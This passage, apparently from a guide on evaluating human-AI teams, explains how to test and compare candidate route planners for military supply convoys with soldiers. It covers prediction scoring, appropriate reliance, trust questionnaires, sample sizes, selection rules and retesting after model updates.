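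Five sessions are too few for the surprises that matter most here. If a planner does something baffling in one session in ten, five sessions have only a 41% chance of revealing it. A 90% chance takes 22 sessions, because 0.9^22 is just under 0.1. For a surprise that occurs in one session in a hundred, a 90% chance takes 230 sessions, which no unit will provide. The remedy is to make surprises more likely in each session by choosing cases in which the planner is likely to go wrong. For example, finding a problem with how the planner handles snow requires a session with snow, however many soldiers take part.

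The formula assumes that sessions are independent and that p is the same for everyone, which is only roughly true. It also covers only finding problems, so deciding which of two candidates people predict more accurately takes a statistical comparison.

### Language models as participants

Recent evidence suggests that language models are poor substitutes for missing test participants, such as when a tester needs 22 soldiers and can get only six. In Hong and Roth's 2026 study, language models gained more from explanations than people did, so a test with simulated participants would have made the explanations look more useful than they were.

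The 2025 Hanabi experiment suggests the same conclusion. Scores with AI partners predicted people's ratings poorly, although those partners were game-playing agents rather than language models.

Vafa and colleagues had more success with their small stand-in model, but they had thousands of human judgements, and a tester with a new planner has none. A stand-in might become useful once many operators have made predictions about similar systems, if the tester checks the model against new people each time.

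Until then, a language model can help to rehearse a session. It may spot a card with no rainfall figure or an instruction that makes no sense, so the mistake can be fixed before a soldier takes part.

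## Measuring and comparing candidates with users

A few early sessions can show that a planner confuses soldiers, but finding out which of two planners confuses them less requires measurements from more people. Testers should measure whether operators can predict the system's next decision and its failures, how much effort they need to use it, and whether they rely on it when they should. A candidate can do well on one measure and badly on another, so testers should decide before the trial which matters most for the job.

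### Scoring predictions

The basic test is to show the soldier a situation, ask what the planner will do and count how often she is right. The raw count can be flattering. If the planner approves 75% of farm tracks, somebody who has never seen it can score 75% by answering "approved" every time. A corrected score takes out what guessing would earn:

corrected score = (share right − share right by guessing) / (1 − share right by guessing)

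A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A soldier who is right about this planner 80% of the time scores (0.80 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.20. If she is right 75% of the time about a second planner, which approves only half the tracks, she scores (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.50. She understands the second planner much better, although her raw score for it is lower.

Testers should state what kind of guessing they assumed. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic of the same form, assumes a guesser who says "approved" only as often as the soldier does. If the soldier says it 75% of the time, guessing is right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, and the same 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.47 instead of 0.20.

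The corrected score still doesn't show which decisions a user predicts correctly. Suppose the planner approves 75 tracks out of 100 and refuses 25. Cole correctly predicts 72 of the approvals and 8 of the refusals, while Ruiz predicts 60 and 20. Both are right 80% of the time, but Ruiz predicts 80% of the refusals and Cole only 32%. If a refusal means a four-hour detour, Ruiz can plan for it more often. The tester should therefore report a separate score for each kind of decision.

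A soldier can also score well by assuming that the planner will do what she would do. If they agree at 30 forks out of 40, she scores 75% without knowing anything about the planner. The forks where they disagree are the ones that test her mental model, so the set needs plenty of them, and they should be scored separately. To find them, the tester has to ask the soldier which road she would take herself, preferably on a day before she makes her predictions, so that one answer doesn't influence the other. The tester should mix these forks with the rest without identifying them, because if there are only two roads and the soldier knows that the planner disagrees with her, she can get every answer right by naming the other one.

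Testing whether soldiers can predict failures requires a different question, such as "Will the planner get this case right?" Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. If the planner fails in 10 cases out of 100, a soldier who never expects a failure is right 90% of the time. A soldier who foresees 7 of the 10 failures but raises 14 false alarms is right only 83% of the time, yet she is far more useful to the convoy. The two numbers to report are the share of failures a soldier foresees and the share of sound decisions she wrongly doubts. Adding extra failure cases to the test does not in itself distort these shares, although a soldier who meets many failures may start to expect them everywhere.

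It is worth asking participants how well they think they did. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) subtracts the number of answers people got right from the number they thought they did. A soldier who believes she predicted 18 of 20 turns correctly but predicted only 12 scores +6. She is more worrying than a soldier who predicted 12 and knows it, because she has less reason to check.

### Why a prediction test is not enough

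Asking people to predict what an AI system will do makes them pay attention to it, which they may not do at work. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters. Their simulated AI judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a given share of a plate of food, and it was right 75% of the time.

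In the *proxy task*, a simplified version of the real task, 183 people saw the plate, its true fat content and the AI's explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 people judged the plates themselves: 65 saw the AI's answer with explanations, 19 saw only the answer and 18 had no AI. There were two styles of explanation, and people saw each for half of the plates. One showed four photographs of plates that the AI identified as similar. The other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, which sometimes revealed its error, such as mistaking apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

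| | Proxy task | Real task |
|---|---|---|
| People who trusted the AI with photographs more | 58% | 35% |
| People who preferred the AI with photographs | 62% | 37% |
| Right answers when the AI erred, with photographs | 40% | 63% |
| Right answers when the AI erred, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

The proxy scores suggest that the two styles were equally good. In the real task, people caught significantly more of the AI's errors with the photographs, yet most of them trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. A tester who chose by asking people in the real task which style they liked would have picked the worse one. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people found the lists tiring to check and accepted the AI's answer without checking when the task allowed it.

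The study compared explanations, not algorithms, and its participants knew little about the task. Those without the AI answered a yes-or-no question correctly 46% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Experienced drivers choosing roads might behave differently.

Predicting the planner's moves is part of the soldier's real job, so the prediction test is worth keeping. But the tester should also run trials in which the soldier only has to get the convoy through while answering the radio, and measure the results. These trials should come before the prediction test, because an hour of guessing the planner's moves will make her watch it more closely than usual.

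Thinking aloud has a similar effect. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud during the real task, eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the proxy task. They suspect that having to explain themselves made participants think harder about the explanations. Thinking aloud is useful for finding problems early, but participants should work in silence while the tester is scoring them.

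### Usability and workload

Porter and colleagues advise testers to measure at least usability, workload and trust. *Usability* covers whether a system can do what the operator needs and how much effort that takes. *Workload* is how much a task demands of a person compared with what she can give. Performance suffers when workload is very high, or so low that people get bored and stop paying attention.

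Standard questionnaires exist for measuring usability and workload. The System Usability Scale has ten statements and gives a score from 0 to 100. In NASA's Task Load Index, users rate six aspects of workload, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The tester should back up the questionnaires with measures of behaviour, such as how long the soldier takes to find the reason for a detour and how many radio calls she misses while she looks.

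A planner meant to save a soldier work may only replace the work of choosing roads with the work of supervising the planner. Porter and colleagues say that testers will probably need to compare workload with and without the system to show that it falls. They also point out that workload may look unchanged on a quiet day because the soldier still watches the truck whenever she can. The benefit appears when she is too busy to watch and the truck keeps driving competently without her, so the trial needs to include busy periods.

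Boredom takes longer to show up. A crew won't be complacent after only a few days with the planner, and Porter and colleagues recommend a long period of ordinary use before the formal test. This is difficult with several candidates, since each would need its own crew for weeks. A reasonable compromise is to run this test only on the last one or two candidates, and not to treat a short trial as evidence that operators will stay alert.

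Porter and colleagues also urge extreme scepticism when a programme proposes human supervision to fix a weakness that testers have found. They want such programmes to show that the supervisor can step in. For the truck, this means staging bad turns when the soldier isn't expecting any and recording how many she stops in time.

### Trust questionnaires

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known trust scale. Operators rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Seven express trust (e.g. the system is dependable) and five express distrust (e.g. the system is deceptive). The tester usually reverses the distrust ratings and averages all twelve.

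The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses published in 2020, has only nine statements. Four are about whether the operator understands the system, and five are about how well it performs. Separate scores are useful for comparing algorithms because a soldier may understand a planner well and still think it performs badly. The understanding score records only whether she feels that she understands the planner, so the prediction test checks whether she actually does.

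The questions in both scales are about the system as a whole. Porter and colleagues observe that the natural reply to "Do you trust the system?" is "It depends", and they advise measuring trust for each task and condition. Suppose Cole gives the planner 4 out of 7 on dry roads and 4 after rain, while Ruiz gives it 6 and 2. Both average 4, but if the planner is right 95% of the time in the dry and 50% after rain, only Ruiz's trust is well calibrated. Asking twelve questions for every condition would tire people out, so the tester could ask one or two after each block of dry or wet journeys and give the full scale at the end.

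Users' ratings of their reliance on an AI system may be a poor guide to their behaviour, and a high rating is not a good result in itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared such ratings with how often people followed the system's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the evidence behind the advice tended to report less reliance, while those who made more use of the AI's explanations tended to report more. A low rating may therefore come from a careful operator who is doing what the tester would want.

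### Letting operators decline the system

In most military tests, participants must use the equipment being tested. This guarantees data on every planned condition, but it can't show whether they would choose to use the equipment. Porter and colleagues recommend combining structured trials with looser ones in which use is optional. In an optional trial, the soldier can switch the lead truck to manual routing whenever she likes, and the tester records when she does.

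Porter and colleagues argue that soldiers' willingness to use equipment matters even though they must use what they are issued, because units leave behind, switch off or ignore many pieces of equipment despite plans that require them. If a crew is going to route the trucks by hand whenever it rains, it is better for the army to find out before it buys the planner.

When using the planner is optional, the soldiers who keep it on are not a random sample, and neither are the roads they use it on. The records therefore can't show which planner drives better, but they are good evidence of whether people use each planner in the conditions it can handle.

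### Good advice taken and bad advice resisted

How often an operator follows a system's advice is a poor measure of reliance, since the advice may be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring two shares instead. Participants make a decision, see the advice, then decide again.

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of good advice that people adopt. It counts only cases where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and asks how often they ended up right.
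- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of bad advice that people resist. It counts only cases where their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and again asks how often they ended up right.

Suppose Cole and Ruiz each choose between two roads at 60 forks. Each is right at 42 forks without help, and the planner is right at 48. Each soldier and the planner are both right at 33 forks and both wrong at three. That leaves 15 forks where only the planner is right and nine where only the soldier is. Neither soldier changes her mind when the planner agrees with her.

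| | Cole | Ruiz |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice adopted | 12 of 15 (0.80) | 9 of 15 (0.60) |
| Bad advice resisted | 3 of 9 (0.33) | 6 of 9 (0.67) |
| Final choices that match the planner | 54 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Final choices that are right | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

Both soldiers finish with 48 right answers, the same as the planner by itself, but their shares differ, so they need different help. Cole should learn where the planner fails, and Ruiz where it can be trusted. The sum of the two shares measures how well a soldier tells good advice from bad. Anyone who switches at random has shares that add up to 1, however often they switch, because a 70% chance of taking good advice comes with a 30% chance of resisting bad advice. Cole's shares add up to 1.13 and Ruiz's to 1.27, so Ruiz is better at telling good advice from bad.

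A single combined figure can hide this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will tend to improve the combined figure.

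*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. Ten measured the share of good advice that users adopted, and nine the share of bad advice they resisted. Thirteen measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. A tester who measures only overreliance could fail to notice that users are ignoring a good planner.

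The shares ignore every case in which the operator and the system start out equally right or wrong. In the example, the share of bad advice resisted is calculated from nine forks, so one answer changes it by 11 percentage points. The tester needs many cases where the planner is wrong and the soldier is likely to be right, and she may have to pool results from the whole group.

Asking people to decide before they see any advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did, may also change the behavior being measured. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which this step alone made final decisions more accurate, since it forces people to think. A soldier in the field doesn't write down her own choice before she looks at the screen, so some of the trials should show the planner's choice from the start. If the soldiers do clearly worse in those trials, the two shares are too optimistic.

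If the truck turns without offering advice, the tester can instead record the share of good turns that the soldier lets pass and the share of bad turns that she stops. As before, the two shares add up to 1 if she presses the button without telling good turns from bad.

### Measures of teamwork and the use of interviews

Measures of how well a person and a machine work as a team are less developed. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems describes its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". It says that evaluation has to go beyond questionnaires, but that reaction time and accuracy may not capture what people contribute in a complicated operation. Current measures tend to come from one-off test cases that don't treat the person and the machine as partners. The guidebook recommends measuring trust, clarity of roles and *situational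 awareness*, which includes the operator's ability to foresee what happens next, but says that validating such measures will take significant investment. Researchers are still adding new scales, such as the two questionnaires that Attig and colleagues tried out on Hanabi players.

Academic research has the same gaps. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of their 22 experiments used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Most involved one-off decisions with a clear right answer, which suits a track classifier but not a language-model agent whose plan may be only partly good. Few followed people long enough to see their reliance on the AI change.

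Testers have no standard instrument for ranking candidate algorithms, but they can learn a lot from plain measures taken from the job, such as the number of bad turns stopped, the number of good turns interrupted and the hours taken to reach the depot. Teamwork scores can support these measures but shouldn't override them.

Interviews help explain the results. If Ruiz turned the planner off on forest roads, the log would look the same whether she had seen it fail there or dislikes driving under trees. Interviews work best soon after the trial, with the tester replaying particular moments on screen and asking about each one. General questions such as "Did you trust it?" encourage people to give a tidier account of what they did. The tester should pick the moments by rule, for instance every override and every bad turn the soldier accepted, so that she doesn't pick only those that support what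 she hoped to find.

The measures will sometimes conflict. If soldiers say they like a planner but stop it from making good turns, their behaviour is better evidence of what they will do in service. Stated preference still matters, because people who hate a system may find ways to avoid it, but neither it nor one vivid interview should decide the comparison.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A difference between two planners means little if one had easier roads or a nicer screen, so every candidate should face the same cases. This takes care when a system acts over many steps, because two planners that choose differently at the first fork will be on different roads at the second. The tester can return the truck to the same place before each scored decision and measure whole journeys separately.

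The interface should also be the same for every candidate, with the same map, stop button and time limit. Explanations are an exception, because the tester is choosing between candidates partly on what each can accurately show. If she has enough participants, she can test each candidate once without explanations and once with the best accurate explanation it can produce. Any difference between the candidates without explanations comes from how the planners behave, and the change when she adds explanations shows how much the explanations contribute.

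Participants should know the candidates by neutral labels such as Blue and Green. Ideally, the person running the session shouldn't know which is which either, because even a sigh can reveal that person's opinion to participants.

If each soldier tries more than one candidate, a randomly chosen half should start with Blue and the rest with Green. People improve with practice, so a planner that always came last would have an unfair advantage. Buçinca and colleagues varied the order of the two explanation styles this way in their experiments. They also placed the AI's errors at the same six positions out of 24 for everyone, three in each half, so that a run of early mistakes wouldn't put either style at a disadvantage.

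The comparison also needs a group, or a set of trials, in which operators work alone. Without it, the tester may credit the planner with something that the soldiers could do anyway. The system's own score is another useful baseline, and she can compute it without any participants. The food experiment shows why both matter:

| Who decided | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 46% |
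| People with the AI's answers | 68% |
| People with the AI's answers and explanations | 74% |
| The AI without people | 75% |

The teams did much better than people working alone, but no better than the AI working alone. A similar result for the supply trucks would raise the question of whether the soldier is useful in choosing the road, or whether her time would be better spent on cases where the planner is likely to fail.

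### How many people

Suppose the tester wants to know whether soldiers predict Blue correctly 70% of the time and Green 80%. The usual formula for the number of independent predictions about each planner is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that is. With 0.7 and 0.8 this comes to 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290.

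It would be convenient if 15 soldiers making 20 predictions each could supply them. But one soldier's answers resemble each other, because some people are good at this and some are not. If ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person and m is the number of answers each person gives, the total has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each soldier makes 20 predictions and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The tester then needs about 290 × 2.9 = 841 predictions per group, which takes 43 soldiers for each planner, or 86 in all.

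Asking each soldier more questions helps less and less:

| Predictions per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5 | 82 |
| 20 | 43 |
| 40 | 36 |
| 100 | 32 |

With this correlation, each group needs at least about 30 people, however many questions each person answers. That minimum depends a good deal on the correlation. If each person makes 20 predictions, a correlation of 0.05 would require 29 people per group, and a correlation of 0.2 would require 70. Early sessions can give a rough estimate of the correlation.

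Few testers will get 86 soldiers, and Yurkovich had trouble getting 40 Marines. A small trial can still find a large difference, since telling 60% from 80% takes only about 12 people per group. Telling 75% from 80% would take about 159 per group, so a tester with two dozen soldiers shouldn't expect to distinguish nearly equal candidates.

Having the same soldiers try both planners can reduce the number needed, because each person's results on one planner are compared with her own results on the other. If people who are good at predicting Blue are equally good at predicting Green, the same calculation gives about 14 soldiers in total, each making 20 predictions about each planner. If only half of the differences between people carry over from one planner to the other, it gives about 28. However, a soldier who has just learned Blue's habits will expect to find them in Green. This is a serious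 drawback in a test of mental models, and varying which planner comes first only spreads the effect evenly between the two. Separate groups avoid the problem if enough people are available. With only 30, the tester will probably have to test everyone on both planners, leave some days between the sessions, and check whether the first sessions alone lead to the same conclusion.

### Analysing repeated answers

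The simplest honest analysis gives each soldier one score per planner and compares those scores. It treats 43 soldiers as 43 pieces of evidence and not as 860. A *mixed model* makes fuller use of the data by estimating how good each person is and how hard each case is, along with the difference between the planners:

log-odds of a right answer = average + effect of the planner + effect of the person + effect of the case

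The term for the case matters because the forks, like the soldiers, are a sample. If Green's advantage comes entirely from two unusual forks, adding more soldiers will make the result look more certain without making it more likely to hold on other roads.

Researchers don't always account for repeated answers from the same person in published studies. Buçinca and colleagues report that explanations improved overall accuracy from 68% to 74% (p = 0.02), but their figures for that test imply that it treated all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. With 24 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, the correction factor would be 3.3. The test statistic would fall from 5.1 to about 1.5, below the roughly 4 needed for significance. Their result on the AI's errors, 63% against 48%, is safer because that test compared each person's results with the two styles.

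The tester should also name her main measure before the trial. If she compares two equally good planners on ten unrelated measures, she has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level. The other nine can still suggest things to look into.

Finally, the size of a difference is more useful to people choosing a planner than whether it is statistically significant. If 43 soldiers per planner predict Blue 70% of the time and Green 80%, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about seven points, so the true advantage could be anything from 3 to 17 points. A 17-point advantage might justify choosing a slower planner when a 3-point advantage would not. With ten soldiers per planner, the margin would be about 14 points, and the same results would not rule out that Blue is easier to predict.

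## Choosing a candidate and retesting when it changes

Since the measures from a trial can conflict, the tester should write down in advance how they will settle the choice, and have whoever answers for the trucks approve the rules. Otherwise anyone with a favourite can find a weighting that makes it win. For the convoy, the rules might be:

1. Reject any planner that chooses the right road less than 80% of the time by itself.
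2. Reject any planner if soldiers stop fewer than 54 of 60 staged turns that would take a truck into deep water.
3. Choose the remaining planner with the best team result. If the leaders are too close to separate, choose the one that soldiers predict best.

Rule 2 is separate because an average treats all mistakes alike, and good choices at the next ten forks don't make up for losing a truck in the water. Sixty turns is a modest test. If soldiers missed one dangerous turn in 20, they would still stop all 60 about 5% of the time (0.95^60), so even a perfect result can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 5%.

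The tester should also decide in advance what happens if every planner fails. Otherwise somebody will argue for the least bad one, even though the soldiers could keep choosing the roads themselves.

### Three planners that win on different measures

Suppose 30 soldiers try three planners. With each one they make 40 scored choices and face two staged dangerous turns. By themselves they choose the right road 75% of the time. The figures are invented:

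| | Rule list | Tree ensemble | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, planner alone | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Corrected prediction score | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Dangerous turns stopped | 58 of 60 | 55 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Soldiers who preferred it | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| Right choices, soldier and planner | 91% | 88% | 93% |

Rule 2 rejects the learned policy, even though it is the most accurate and has the best team result. Few commanders would accept the extra trucks it would send into the water in exchange for fewer wrong roads. If each planner makes ten dangerous turns in 1,000 choices, the learned policy would save the convoy 20 wrong roads per 1,000 choices compared with the rule list. But it would send about three trucks into the water per 1,000 choices, while the rule list would send one per 3,000.

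The developer has a better case if the learned policy rarely makes such turns. If it made one in every 1,000 choices, it would lose about as many trucks as the rule list. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the policy would have to make about 3,000 choices without a single dangerous turn (0.999^3000 is about 5%), and those choices would have to include flooded fords. A simulator could run that many if it modelled water properly. Until somebody has run this test, the learned policy should not be used.

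The rule list is therefore three points ahead of the tree ensemble. The margin of error on this gap is between two and five points, depending on how consistently the same soldiers do well with both planners. The rule list wins under rule 3 either way, because soldiers also predict it far better.

Developers still need to find out why the soldiers preferred the ensemble. Perhaps the rule list sends them on long detours around tracks that they can see are dry. If so, developers can raise one limit and list every decision that changes, which is much harder with the ensemble's hundreds of trees. But if crews switched the rule list off whenever they could, they wouldn't get its 91% in service, and the ensemble might be the better choice.

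### Remedies short of rejection

The army may prefer to repair the learned policy, since it is the most accurate of the three. The simplest remedy is to keep it away from places where it fails, here by planning routes without fords. The evidence for such limits comes mostly from calculations, like the earlier example of relying on the planner only in dry weather. A limit works only if testers have found the failures and someone can recognize the condition in time. It also reduces how often the policy can be used. A ban on wet roads might exclude a fifth of journeys in summer and most in November.

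Developers can instead constrain the planner with fixed rules, for example by making the truck halt at any water until the soldier approves the crossing. Such a rule is short enough to check by hand, even though the network behind it isn't. *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems* (Singh, 2025) compares several ways of dividing decisions between a person and an AI on routes that may be mined. In one, every case where the AI's confidence falls below a fixed threshold goes to a human expert. The people in the comparison are also modelled, one of them with a "paranoia" that grows with every all-clear, so the comparison can't show what real soldiers would do.

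A rule based on measured water depth is safer than one based on the planner's confidence. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) warns that classifiers' confidence scores are often poorly calibrated, and that some systems have no meaningful measure of confidence.

Training requires more of the operator. Players of the Marvin game could learn to recognize consistent errors, but they got feedback after every decision. Soldiers could get similar feedback by training on recorded fords and being shown the planner's choice and the outcome each time. Training can also do harm if it makes people trust a system too readily, as it did with the Patriot crews.

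The evidence on interface changes is mixed. A warning about an unusual case seemed to help in the flat-price experiments, but explanations made people more likely to accept bad advice in the 2021 study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues. For a danger like deep water, the halt is the best of these remedies because it still works when the soldier is talking on the radio.

### Signs that a remedy has failed

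A repaired planner should face the threshold that it failed, with new cases and soldiers who took no part in the first trial. It also needs a new team result, because a planner that halts at every ford is a different system to work with. Beyond that, each remedy has its own way of failing:

- Limits fail if dangerous turns occur outside the banned conditions, or if crews use the planner inside them anyway.
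- A fixed rule can fail by triggering too often. If the truck halts at 30 puddles for every real ford, soldiers will start approving crossings without looking.
- Training has failed if crews stop 56 of the 60 turns on the day of the course and 44 a month later.
- A new warning may make soldiers stop more dangerous turns and just as many extra good ones. In that case it has made them more cautious without helping them tell the two apart.

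The tester should also limit the number of attempts. If crews really stop only 80% of dangerous turns, they have about a 3% chance of passing by luck a test that requires them to stop 54 out of 60. If the tester tries five repaired versions that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 15%.

### How an update can undo the choice

Suppose the army picks a planner, and a year later the supplier delivers a more accurate version. The crews have spent that year learning when to rely on the old one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the full version of their workshop paper, borrow an idea from software engineering, where an update is *backward compatible* if older programs still work with it. They measure how far an update preserves what users have learned with a *compatibility score*:

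C(h₁, h₂) = Σ_x A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ_x A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old model, h₂ is the new one, and A is 1 if the model recommends the right action in case x and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right.

Suppose the old model is right in 80 cases out of 100. The operator knows which 80 and relies on the model for those. She decides the other 20 herself and gets 80% of them right. The new model is right in 90 cases, but it gets 8 of the 80 cases the old model got right wrong, so the compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.90.

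| | Old model | New model, same habits | New model, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases left to the model | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Right among those | 80 | 72 | 90 |
| Right among her own | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| Team total | 96 | 88 | 98 |

The update makes the model ten points better, but the team performs eight points worse while the operator relearns when the model fails. If she learns the new failures perfectly, the team ends up two points better than before the update. The update therefore raises the team's average performance only if she relearns within the first fifth of the time before the next one. With monthly updates, she has about six days.

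The score of 0.90 gives little reassurance in this example because it is close to the lowest possible. The new model makes only ten errors, so it can lose at most ten of the 80 cases the old model got right, which would give 0.875. Counting the new errors is more informative, and eight of the new model's ten errors are new. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) reports that researchers call such errors *negative flips*. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) mentions a later alternative to the compatibility score that is based on incorrect predictions.

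Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with the Marvin game. Players judged 150 objects, and after the 75th the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update introduced no new errors. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares. These players scored better than they would have without the update. Other players got an equally accurate Marvin that made errors in new places, and they scored worse than they would have without the update. Performance later stabilized as players relearned.

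The researchers also measured how compatible models are with their earlier versions after ordinary retraining. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, bad loans and deaths in hospital on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions. Compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Three of the six comparisons used logistic regression, which is fairly interpretable, but it did no better overall than the neural networks, so choosing an interpretable algorithm doesn't prevent the problem.

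These figures probably exaggerate what happens in service, since few updates multiply the training data by 25. In the lowest score, the new model got right only 40% of the cases the old one had got right. If the old model was right more than half the time, the new one was wrong in over 30% of all cases, which is odd for an improved model. However, Bansal and colleagues measured improvement by how well the models ranked cases, and a model can get better at ranking without giving more correct yes-or-no answers.

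Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

L_c = L + λ_c · D

L is the ordinary loss, which measures how wrong the new model is. D is the same loss counted only on cases that the old model got right. With λ_c at 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts double. On all three datasets, developers could gain some compatibility while giving up little accuracy, but they had to give up more for high compatibility. A tester can ask the supplier for a few versions trained with different values of λ_c, just as she might ask for rule lists of different lengths.

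*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user's experience. This improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, though the benefit varied widely between users. Personalization would be a poor fit for the convoy because soldiers hand trucks over to one another, and a warning from the last crew would be about a different planner.

### Explaining what changed

Crews might relearn faster if someone told them what had changed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for when even experts can't say why a new version answers the same input differently from the old one. Ordinary post hoc explanations don't help, because they describe only the current version. Hatherley considers "update cards" that list changes in a model's performance, limits and error boundary. He doubts that the cards would help much with particular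 decisions, or that developers could keep producing them if updates came every other day.

Bansal and colleagues add that an update can move errors to so many places that no readable summary is possible. This is an argument for the rule list, because its update card could describe the whole change in one sentence, such as "The rain limit in rule 2 is now 18 mm instead of 20."

Hatherley also notes that if two hospitals retrain their copies of a system on their own data, a doctor who moves between them can get different diagnoses for identical patients, even without an announced update. A soldier who transfers between convoys could face the same inconsistency.

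### What happens when deployed models change often

According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and the backlash was so severe that the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses what users wrote during the backlash. Many had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building prompts and routines around them, and they lost that work without notice. Some also found GPT-5 unreliable for complex professional tasks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that users also discussed notice periods, how quickly models were retired and whether the replacement was ready.

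People who join a protest aren't typical users, and many of these protesters were attached to GPT-4o as a companion, which is unlikely with a route planner. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) compared opinion before and after each model release in a broader sample of 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. They found a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around GPT-5.1. Anthropic's releases, however, coincided on average with a rise of 3.0 percentage points in positive posts and a fall of 4.4 points in negative ones. So users don't dislike updates in general, and they seem to object partly to being forced to change. But the posts only record opinions, and a user can be delighted with a new model and still rely on it when they shouldn't.

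There is little evidence on whether people work worse after an update. Hatherley's claim that team performance drops sharply is based on the Marvin game. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that 23 were one-off designs in which neither the person nor the system adapted. Almost none tested whether adaptation improves joint results over time.

Some of the work users put into one model does carry over to the next. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a working system from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new model, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a clearly better one. Some rewritten prompts reduced errors on the team's basic test set, mainly by making the model decline to answer more often, but accuracy fell on a second test set. A supplier's report that an update passed its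 tests may therefore be weak evidence of how the updated model will perform on the convoy's roads.

### What should trigger a retest

A new version of the model is the obvious reason to retest, even if the supplier has only retrained the same algorithm. Changes to the software around the model are also a reason, because a hidden step there can change the system's behaviour while the model stays the same. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, a 2024 paper on image generators, describes an experiment with 2,059 people. Some of them used a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts before the image model received them, and nobody told them that this might happen.

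The conditions of use can also change while the planner stays the same. The convoy may move north, carry heavier loads or get new cameras. In Hatherley's example, a hospital replaces its records software, and a diagnostic model may then misread the same information in its new format.

The logs can reveal changes that nobody announced. If crews stopped 4% of turns in May and 9% in June, either the planner or the crews have changed. A sudden fall may mean that soldiers have stopped watching. When the supplier hosts the model, the tester should also run a fixed set of cases through it every week and compare the answers with last week's.

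### A small retest

Few units can supply 30 soldiers for every update, so most retesting has to be done on a computer. The tester runs the old and new versions on the same few hundred cases and lists every decision that changed. If no decisions changed and the conditions of use are the same, she can usually stop there. If the new version makes even one new dangerous turn, she should test it with soldiers before any crew uses it. For other changes, she can set a maximum number of new errors in advance.

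This comparison requires cases with known right answers, which are hard to get for tracks the truck avoided. Where the right answer is unknown, she can still count the decisions that changed, because a soldier has to relearn those whether or not they improved.

*Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) adapts prompts to a new model by concentrating on cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The same cases make good cards for soldiers. A session might use 24 cards, with eight new errors, four cases that the update fixed and 12 in which nothing changed, and it could go like this:

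1. Recruit about 12 soldiers who know the old version well. Newcomers have no old habits for the update to upset.
2. Tell them that the planner has changed, but not how, and have them predict its decisions on half of the cards.
3. Give them the update card, then have them predict the rest. If they do no better, the card needs rewriting.
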